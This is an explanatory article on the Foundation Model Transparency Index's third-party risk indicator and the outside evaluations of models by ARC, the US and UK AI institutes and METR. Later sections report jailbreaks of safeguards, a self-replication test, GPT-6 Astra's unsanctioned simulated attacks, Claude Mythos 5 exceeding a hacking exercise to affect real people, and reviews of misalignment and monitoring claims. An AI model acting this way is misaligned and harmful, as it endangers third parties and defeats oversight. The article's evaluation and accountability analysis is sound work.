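# Independent risk assessment of foundation models: the third-party risks indicator of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

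## What the third-party risks indicator asks

In an independent risk assessment of a foundation model, people outside the company that built the model test it for possible harms. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that other people then adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama are examples. A few companies build the most prominent ones, and thousands of other firms and many millions of people rely on them. The possible harms include giving users biased or invented answers and helping people commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or design a pathogen.

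Developers look for such harms themselves. One common method is red-teaming: testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The developer then reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a document that it publishes at release. (Some developers use the name "model card" or "technical report" for much the same thing.)

Outsiders have reason to look beyond a system card, because the developer chooses which risks to look for, designs the tests, decides which results to publish, and sells the product. This doesn't make the results false, but it does make them hard to check. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on their disclosures. On average, they earned 62% of the available points for describing and testing what their models can do, and 24% of the points for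 their models' risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tested their main models extensively, but often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. When outsiders can't repeat a developer's test, they have to run their own to check the result.

### The index behind the indicator

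The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures how much developers tell the public about their models. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first edition in October 2023, and further editions followed in May 2024 and December 2025. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models hosts the index. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and each "yes" is worth one point. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered "upstream" matters (the data, labor and computing power that go into a model), 33 the model itself, and 35 "downstream" matters (distribution and use).

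Seven of the 33 model indicators are about risks. Two cover whether the developer describes its model's risks and demonstrates them with examples a layperson can follow. Four cover the developer's own tests for unintentional harm, such as bias, and intentional harm, such as fraud, and whether outsiders could reproduce those tests. The seventh, number 56 on the list, is the third-party risks indicator.

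The researchers score each developer on a single flagship model, roughly its most prominent or most capable one. OpenAI's 2023 score therefore covered only GPT-4. The researchers count only what developers themselves have made public. For the 2023 edition, they searched each company's website and documents, and two researchers scored every indicator separately. The two agreed 85.2% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores, and eight of the ten did. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 agreed. They kept all 100 indicators and the standard for each, so the wording of indicator 56 below applies to both editions. The 2025 edition replaced it.

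### The three-part rule

The indicator's question is short: "Are the model's risks evaluated by third parties?" On its own it would be an easy one to pass, since somebody somewhere has probably probed any popular model for bad behavior. The scoring notes that Bommasani and colleagues attached to it are a good deal narrower. A developer earns the point only if all of the following hold:

1. A third party has evaluated the model's risks.
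2. The results of that evaluation are public.
3. The developer's own materials disclose the results or refer to them.

The notes define third parties as "entities that are significantly or fully independent of the developer". The word "significantly" gives scorers some discretion. A firm that the developer chose and paid might qualify, because the notes don't restrict who pays or selects the evaluator (who should count as independent is disputed). The notes give an optional example in which the developer lets the third party choose a method different from the developer's own.

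The notes also set few requirements for the evaluation itself, which is odd given the neighboring indicators. To earn the points for its own risk tests, a developer must measure the model's behavior precisely, cover several risks, and report the results no later than the model's release. Indicator 56 requires none of this of the third-party evaluation. Under its wording, a narrow, purely descriptive study published a year after release could qualify.

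The requirement that results be public is stricter. Under the notes, a developer gets no point for stating that outsiders tested its model if the results stay private. This follows from the design of the whole index, whose makers wanted scores that anyone could reproduce and that served accountability to the public, and accepted that governments or clients might know more. As a result, some serious testing earns nothing. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged a middle ground between secrecy and full publication, such as disclosure to a government or to business customers, and said that giving credit for it could encourage more of it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) offers a reason to keep the requirement. It argues that commitments and laws increasingly favor private disclosure, which alone cannot produce the trust that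 public disclosure can. That report concerns the effects of models after release, but the argument applies just as well to risk tests.

If part of the evaluation stays private, the scorers have discretion to award the point anyway, provided the developer or its outside evaluator explains why. For example, if an outside laboratory found that certain prompts draw dangerous biological instructions out of a model, it could publish the finding but withhold the prompts, explaining that printing them would help an attacker. The exception covers only part of the evaluation, so an explanation for withholding everything would presumably fail. The matching indicator for capabilities, number 46, has the same three conditions but no such exception, which makes sense because a full account of what a model does well is less often dangerous to publish.

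Finally, the scorers must be able to find the outside evaluation, or a reference to it, in the developer's own materials. A link is enough, but a published evaluation that the developer never mentions earns nothing. Indicator 56 therefore measures whether the developer has acknowledged an independent source on its model's risks, rather than whether such a source exists. This is consistent with the index's focus on developers' transparency, but the drawback is that a developer can earn the point by citing one favorable study while leaving several critical ones unmentioned.

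### Why open weights are not enough

Indicator 56 covers evaluations that third parties have already done, but two other indicators in the 2023 list cover whether third parties can evaluate a model. Indicator 49 is about evaluating the model's limitations, meaning the things it cannot do. Indicator 61 is about evaluating its mitigations, meaning the steps the developer has taken at the level of the model to reduce its risks. According to the notes, a developer can earn either point even if no third party has yet done the evaluation. For limitations, the developer only has to offer the model through an online interface for programmers (an API) or release its weights, with nothing in the usage policy that restricts such testing.

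The difference matters most for developers that release their model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, alter and test the model without asking permission. That is about as much opportunity as an outsider can get, and it earns developers points elsewhere in the index, for full external access and for limitations. But releasing the weights doesn't mean that anyone has tested the model for risks, or that the developer has cited the test. In 2023 Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI all had flagship models with open weights, and all three earned the access and limitations points but not the point for third-party risk evaluation.

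Nine of the ten developers earned the limitations point in 2023. The exception was Inflection, which then gave outsiders no access to its model that the index recognized. None of the ten earned the mitigations point, which is puzzling because the indicator requires only that third-party evaluation be possible, and it is especially puzzling for models with open weights. This may be partly because a safeguard is hard to judge without comparing the model to a version that lacks it. The scorers may also have applied a stricter standard than the written one, since Bommasani and colleagues summarize the result by saying that no developer provided third-party assessments of how well its mitigations work. The notes do not require that any such assessments have taken place.

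### Four invented developers

An example shows how the conditions combine. Imagine four companies, each with one flagship model.

Arden asks a university laboratory to test whether Arden's model helps people write convincing scam emails. The laboratory posts its report online, and Arden's system card links to it.

Brook gives a security firm six weeks of access to its model under a confidentiality agreement. The model's system card says that outside experts tested it for dangerous uses. Neither Brook nor the firm publishes any results or explains why not.

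Corley releases its model's weights. Two groups of academics download the model and publish papers on the abusive text it produces. Corley mentions neither paper in its documentation.

Dunmore employs a large red team and prints fifty pages of its findings. No outsider has evaluated the model.

| Developer | Has a third party evaluated the risks? | Are the results public? | Do the developer's materials refer to them? | Point |
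|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Brook | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Corley | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Dunmore | No | No outside results exist | No | 0 |

Only Arden earns the point. The other three score zero for different reasons. Corley could earn the point right away by adding a link to a web page. Brook would need to publish all or most of the security firm's findings and give a reason for withholding the rest. Dunmore would need to invite an outside assessor, or at least wait for one to evaluate its model independently. In the meantime, its fifty pages may well earn it several of the other risk points.

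Ranking the four by how well anyone understands their models' risks would also be a mistake. The public has two independent papers on Corley's model and one on Arden's, but Brook's model may have had the hardest test.

Under a general rule of the index, a developer that openly says it does not do something usually gets the point for saying so. Dunmore probably could not get the point by writing that no third party has evaluated its model, because the notes to indicator 56 require an evaluation, while the notes to some other indicators state that disclosing that something is not done is enough. But the text does not explicitly rule it out.

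### What the point leaves unmeasured

Arden passed, but its point does not show that the university laboratory did good work. The rule sets no minimum for the number of prompts, the skill of the testers or the soundness of their method. The scorers were also lenient. Bommasani and colleagues write that they usually rounded up when a developer seemed to deserve about half a point, and that they read companies' documents with deference. Some weak evaluations will have passed as a result.

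A point on the third-party risks indicator also does not show how much access the assessor had to the model. Black-box access lets a tester type inputs and read outputs, but not see the weights, the details of training or the model's internal activity. A tester with the weights can do much more, such as retrain the model to see whether its safeguards survive. The index has separate indicators for both kinds of access, but they cover what the developer offers outsiders in general, not what access a particular assessor had or for how long.

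The severity of the findings doesn't affect the score either, by design. Bommasani and colleagues stress that transparency is not the same as responsibility, and they use wages as an example. A developer that discloses that it pays its data workers one cent an hour earns the wage point, while one that pays $20 an hour and doesn't disclose it does not. Likewise, Arden gets its point whether the laboratory found the model harmless or very good at scamming people. If bad findings lowered the score, developers would have one more reason to leave them out of their system cards.

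Indicator 56 does not cover what Arden did about the report. Arden might have retrained the model, delayed its release, or linked to the report and changed nothing. Other indicators cover mitigations, but in 2023 they did not require a developer to match each safeguard to the finding that prompted it. The scorers often found that the connection between the risks developers named and the safeguards they described was vague or missing.

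## Which developers earned the point, 2023 to 2025

Four of the ten developers in the 2023 edition earned the third-party risks point: OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs. All four kept their models' weights private. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which had released their models' weights, did not earn it, and neither did Google, Amazon or Inflection.

Earning the point had little to do with a company's overall transparency. Meta had the highest total that year, 54 out of 100, followed by Hugging Face, while AI21 Labs scored 25. Bommasani and colleagues gave Meta and OpenAI four of the seven risk points each, more than any other company. Since Meta missed the point for outside evaluation, all four of its points must have come from its own descriptions and tests. Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs each earned only two risk points, one of them for outside evaluation.

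Ten developers are too few to show that open-weight developers neglect outside evaluation, though a company that lets anyone download its model may feel less need to arrange tests or keep track of the tests that other people run. If four points were assigned at random among ten companies, all three open-weight ones would miss out, as they did here, one time in six. The pattern also did not hold in the next edition.

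Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) explains OpenAI's point in *OpenAI*, its 2024 score report on GPT-4. The scorers credited an extensive evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. GPT-4's system card discusses the evaluation and directs readers to a fuller account on the group's website, so all three conditions hold. The score report cites OpenAI's March 2023 technical report and marks the information as old, so the same evaluation presumably earned the 2023 point as well.

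In the same score report, OpenAI got zero for its own tests of unintentional harm, because it gave too little detail about the prompts, and zero for its tests of intentional harm, because they were neither quantitative nor rigorous enough. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation scored higher but did not have to meet either standard, so the scores can't establish that it was the better piece of work, though it may well have been.

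### 2024: developers report on themselves

In 2024, the index's researchers switched from searching the web to using developers' own reports. They published these reports, so a company could earn points for information it had not previously made public. Wan and colleagues report that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average total score rose from 37 to 58, and much of the rise came from these new disclosures. They accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

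This change matters for indicator 56, whose third condition requires the developer's own materials to refer to the outside evaluation. A developer that had never mentioned an outside study could now do so in its report to the index.

OpenAI kept its point. BigCode, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, gained one for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code and whose weights anyone can download. Its evidence, given in Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow*, differs greatly from OpenAI's. BigCode cited two papers by other people and no test that it had arranged. One was Meta's paper on its rival model Code Llama, for which Meta had run StarCoder through some standard safety tests for comparison. One test measured how often a model's answers were both truthful and informative, and another how often its text was toxic. The second paper, *CodexLeaks*, studies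 how code-writing models leak private information, and its title names GitHub Copilot rather than StarCoder.

Meta's results count as third-party results under the rule. Meta had no reason to favor a competitor's model, although it might have been tempted to make it look worse. But a few figures in a comparison table earn the same single point as a much more thorough evaluation devoted to one model's dangers. The score report for StarCoder lists only the Code Llama paper as a reference, and no BigCode document, so the developers' submission to the index may itself have met the third condition. This is hard to settle because the scorers left the justification blank.

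Hugging Face went from none of the seven risk points in 2023 to all seven in 2024, mostly because the researchers scored a different model with different partners. They scored the older BLOOMZ in 2023 and StarCoder in 2024. In the score report, only one of StarCoder's seven points, for demonstrating risks, is marked as based on new information.

IBM is the real developer most like Dunmore, the invented company with fifty pages of its own findings and no outside evaluator. In 2024, IBM's language model Granite earned all four points for the company's own risk tests. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* records that the company disclosed nothing about outside evaluation and scored zero for it.

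### 2025: two new questions

For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and reduced the seven on risk to five. They note that developers often contract experts to look for risks, but that it is unclear how independent those experts are. The two indicators that replaced number 56 therefore cover the arrangement between developer and evaluator. In July 2026 the index's home page still presented this edition as the latest.

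The external risk evaluation indicator measures whether the developer discloses the parties it has contracted to evaluate the model's risks. The scoring notes, which appear in full in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, call for statistics on how many for-profit and nonprofit organizations, government bodies, independent contractors and researchers the developer has contracted. The parties don't have to be independent of the developer and may evaluate the model after its release. A developer that reports no such contracts also gets the point.

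The pre-deployment risk evaluation indicator is harder to satisfy. It covers outside entities that evaluated the model before deployment, and it still requires them to be significantly or fully independent. To earn the point, a developer must name the evaluators and disclose the terms of the work and any payment between the parties. The terms include who decides whether the results are published and how much control the developer has over them. If a confidentiality agreement covers some of the terms, the developer may leave those out as long as it names every evaluator. Here too, a developer can earn the point by stating that no outsider evaluated the model.

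Neither indicator keeps the strictest part of the old rule, which required the results to be published. Brook, the invented company whose security firm published nothing, could earn both points by naming the firm and describing the contract. Dunmore could earn both by saying that it had no outside evaluators. But Arden, which linked to a university's public findings, would miss the pre-deployment point if it did not disclose the terms on which the university worked.

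Five of the 13 developers earned the external risk evaluation point: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI models to businesses, earned the pre-deployment point. The totals for the risk indicators imply that no other developer did.

Stanford CRFM denied Anthropic the pre-deployment point because the company named its outside evaluators without disclosing the terms of engagement. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic named the US agency responsible for nuclear security, the UK government's AI testing body (UK AISI), the US institute now called CAISI, Deloitte, and Apollo Research, which assessed an early version for sabotage.

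OpenAI fell short in the same way. Its o3 system card names METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes. The card doesn't disclose the terms or any information about payments, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The scorers were more generous on the external indicator, where they credited OpenAI with disclosing two contracted parties. But the passage they quoted mentions only that OpenAI gave the US and UK institutes early access, which does not clearly amount to a contract.

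IBM earned both points. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company says it paid two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to red-team some of its Granite models before release, and that it has no control over the results, which the firms send directly to IBM. IBM also gave free early access to two organizations that publish model rankings, Salesforce and LMSYS Chatbot Arena. They share their results with IBM privately, and IBM can then decline to have them published. This gives IBM a good deal of influence over what outsiders learn. IBM got the point because it disclosed this arrangement, which is consistent with how the index treats unfavorable disclosures elsewhere.

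Writer's pre-deployment point is the hardest to defend. The company named one outside evaluator, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures a fairly mundane capability, how well a model calls on other software to carry out tasks. Writer stated that the leaderboard controlled the release of its results, had to show them to Writer first, and exchanged no money with the company. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* accepts this as a full answer. Yet on the external indicator, the scorers gave Writer zero and remarked that it was unclear what risk evaluations the leaderboard carries out.

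The index's own materials probably contributed to this. The sample answer for the pre-deployment indicator describes a capabilities evaluation, although the indicator's title is about risk. A company following the sample could easily have concluded that a capabilities test was enough.

The scorers seem to have given names more weight on the external indicator than the written rule does. The indicator's notes require numbers and make names optional. IBM gave names, and the scorers reasoned that anyone could work out the numbers from them. Writer said it had contracted one outside party to test for bias and other risks, but it got zero partly because it had not named the party. The zero is defensible, because Writer also didn't say what kind of organization the party was.

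### Comparing the editions

The share of developers with a point hardly changed between the first and third editions, from four of ten in 2023 to five of 13 on the external indicator in 2025. The similarity is a coincidence, because the question had changed and more than half of the companies were different. Comparing the six developers that appeared in all three editions is somewhat fairer.

| | 2023: third-party risks | 2025: external risk evaluation | 2025: pre-deployment risk evaluation |
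|---|---|---|---|
| Must the results be public? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the developer disclose terms and payments? | No | No | Yes, except terms under a confidentiality agreement |
| Can a developer score by reporting that it has no such evaluators? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| All developers scored | 4 of 10 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
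| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Among these six, three had the point in 2023, four had the external point in 2025, and none had the pre-deployment point. These counts don't reliably show progress or decline, because a change of rule alone can reverse the order of the companies. Under the old rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have passed in 2025, since Anthropic's system card includes findings from outside evaluators and OpenAI's has a section on third-party assessments. IBM would probably have failed, since its answer mentions no published findings from its red-teamers. Under the new pre-deployment rule, IBM passes and the other two fail.

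For the same reason, IBM's rise from zero in 2024 to two points in 2025 is hard to interpret. The company may have hired outside testers after the 2024 index, or it may already have had them and been willing to answer the 2025 question but not the 2024 one.

Changes in the sample also affect the results. Cohere earned the point in 2023 but was not among the 13 developers in the 2025 index. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and none earned either point. Adding four companies without a point lowers the average even if no existing developer discloses less.

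In 2025, seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index's researchers prepared the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Four of the seven companies that submitted reports earned the external point, compared with only Anthropic among the other six. Both pre-deployment points went to companies that wrote their own reports. This is unsurprising, since system cards rarely include contract terms, which a company can supply in a sentence or two.

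This doesn't prove that writing a report causes a higher score. Companies that are already open are presumably more willing to take part, and OpenAI wrote its own report and still left out the terms. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so a falling score could reflect less cooperation with the index as well as less disclosure to the public. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably influences the scores.

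### How far to trust a yes or no

Agreement between the two scorers barely changed from 2023 to 2024, when it was 85.3%, and rose to 89.4% in 2025. These figures are respectable but less impressive than they look, because with only two possible answers, scorers who said "yes" at random, at the average rate for each year, would still agree slightly more than half the time. The figures also cover all 100 indicators, and the ones on outside evaluation take more judgment to score than whether a company has released its weights. Most importantly, two scorers can agree on a point that the evidence doesn't support, so even high agreement wouldn't be reassuring in a case like Writer's leaderboard.

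One objection to yes-or-no scoring is that it discards too much information. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation of GPT-4 and a rival's comparison table for StarCoder each earned one point, while Anthropic's long list of named evaluators earned zero on the pre-deployment indicator, the same score as disclosing nothing. The index's designers wanted concrete, decidable indicators, and a scale from one to five would have given the scorers more to disagree about. Bommasani and colleagues also publish the reasons for their scores, so readers can see why a developer earned a point. This answers the objection well when the reasons are available, as they are for GPT-4, but helps less with StarCoder.

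The other worry is that companies could game the indicator. Writer's pre-deployment answer repeats the index's sample answer almost word for word, with the leaderboard's name in place of METR's. The terms may still be just as Writer describes them, since people filling in a long form often borrow the example's wording. But the report lists no supporting document, so the scorers apparently had only Writer's statement to go on. A company with no real evaluation could write the same few sentences to get the point.

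The 2025 redesign was partly meant to make it harder to earn points with empty answers. The index's researchers made several indicators stricter so that the information disclosed would be useful, and the requirement to disclose terms and payments fits that aim. The scorers also catch some contradictions. On a neighboring indicator, about whether safeguards work, the company Writer said that it does not mitigate risk in this way, an answer that would normally earn the point. Stanford CRFM gave it zero because Writer had said elsewhere in the same report that it trains its model to reduce risks. This kind of check depends on a company contradicting itself, so it would not expose a consistent account of an evaluation that was trivial or never took place.

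## What outside testers and government institutes did

In four cases from 2023 to 2026, the assessors or the developer published enough about an outside evaluation to show who did the work, what access they had and what they found. In three of them, outsiders tested a model by giving it tasks and recording what it did, a method that can miss things the model is able to do. In the other, METR reviewed Anthropic's written argument that the risk from its models was low and judged whether the argument was sound. Such a review depends on the evidence the developer supplies.

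Testers who examine a model before release can still influence the developer's decision about releasing it, but they often have little time and may get an unfinished version. After release, they can take longer and test the actual product, but the public is already using it by then.

### GPT-4 in 2023

According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to red-team the model before releasing it in March 2023. Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI chose the experts, and acknowledged that its choices favored people with advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to Western, English-speaking countries.

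The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation later helped OpenAI earn the third-party risks point, examined the narrow question of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. This addressed OpenAI's worry about power-seeking, the possibility that a capable AI system would gather money, computing power or influence because these are useful for almost any goal. The center's researchers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. They then looked at whether it could start with a little money on a rented server, earn more, and set up further copies.

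The versions they tested were ineffective at this. OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary. The center's researchers had access to several early versions of GPT-4, but they could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and they never had access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones.

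This makes the result weaker than it first looks. An early version's success would almost certainly have carried over to the final one, but its failure is much less informative about a stronger successor. The public learned about most of the other experts' findings only through OpenAI's summaries and the examples it selected. The team behind the center's evaluation later became METR, the nonprofit in the third case.

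### The joint US and UK tests in 2024

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the institute later reported that the companies were engaging with its pre-release tests. The US founded an institute of the same name within its standards agency, NIST. In August 2024, the US institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

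The two institutes' first joint results covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024. The institutes published their findings four weeks later and described their methods in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Although the results were described as joint, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out that the institutes ran separate tests in parallel and published only the American results on biology.

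US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarizes tests of the model's skills in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and of its safeguards. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The US testers got past the safeguards in most cases, and the UK testers did so routinely. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the results on biology and safeguards alarming. That seems fair as a judgment on the state of safeguards, but the results aren't evidence that Anthropic was unusually careless, since the institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems.

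In December, US AISI and UK AISI published a second evaluation, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which describes three methods. The institutes asked the model questions, usually had another model grade the answers, and had a person check the grades. They also had o1 work as an agent, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools. Finally, scientists watched the model work and probed its limits. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other US agencies helped with the American tests.

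The institutes compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each test, the table shows o1's score and the best score among the earlier models.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 48% | 49% |
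| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The two cybersecurity results conflict. o1's lead of ten percentage points in the American test was four challenges out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The choice of challenges may also have affected the results. All the American challenges were public, so some could have been in the models' training data, while UK AISI had written 32 of its 47 challenges and kept them private. But o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model could, which is harder to attribute to chance alone.

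The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. As with GPT-4, a low score on a pre-release version is poor evidence that the released product lacks a capability. The institutes called their findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources. UK AISI again withheld its biology results.

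Both institutes gave OpenAI their findings before o1's release on December 5 and published them on December 18. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) names the two institutes and states that it does not include their evaluations. Readers on release day could therefore learn that governments had tested o1, but not what the tests had found. Anthropic's announcement of the upgraded Sonnet likewise named both institutes before either had published its results.

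### New names and the work since

In February 2025, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and directed it toward threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit emphasized national security risks, mainly from cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and added the assessment of foreign AI systems. CAISI also became the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, but their tests changed less than the new names suggest, because the 2024 evaluations had already concentrated on biology and cybersecurity.

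The institutes continued to work with developers under their new names. Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filter it uses to block jailbreaks, and they looked for weaknesses in it before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI described joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, and tests of its products for security flaws. Unlike in the o1 evaluation, the testers were helping the developer to repair a safeguard as well as measuring how dangerous a model could be. CAISI also tests models that are already public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone could download.

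UK AISI says it studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in its first two years. It has since published some awkward findings. In a September 2026 evaluation, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

In one of its tests that year, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet connection deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic followed with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which describes the institute's unflattering findings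 in detail. Under the old third-party risks indicator, developers earned credit for this kind of reference to an outside evaluation.

UK AISI still has no guarantee of access to a model before its public release. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the UK government (relayed in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

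### METR's review of an argument

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report, in which it uses its evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. The first was a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released an independent review by METR alongside the report.

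Some later reviews were less favorable to Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, including one used only by its own staff that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, contains eight claims. Anthropic argues, roughly, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It considers undetected severe misalignment that runs through all of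 a model's behavior very unlikely. If such misalignment does exist, it considers monitoring and other safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

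So METR accepted the conclusion but rejected a good part of the support for it. This matters because Anthropic can't keep citing limited capability if its next models are much more capable. It would then need the parts of its argument that METR found weakest.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and ran no tests of their own for the review, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. According to the reviewers, it redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't alter their conclusions.

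Anthropic did withhold part of its own report from the public. The internal version contained examples that were missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding is probably the most useful part of the review, but readers have to take it on trust because the reviewers could not publish the examples.

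METR had much more access for a second review, published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR drew on extensive non-public data for the review, as part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

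METR also tests models directly. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. Research and sabotage require different abilities, so this test doesn't contradict the October review. But it suggests that it is becoming hard for outsiders to check claims that a model isn't capable enough.

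### Zero Energy

UK AISI met the same difficulty with its tests of hacking ability. It runs these on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for the model to find.

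On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

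EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explained that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. A model that succeeded three times in four would complete all 12 runs only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a perfect score. Every run used the same network, however, so the results don't show how the model would do on others. Constantin also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before in its ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to take much longer to complete the range.

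Several conditions limit the result. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the scores don't reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. This is the most troublesome of the three conditions because Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a well-secured network.

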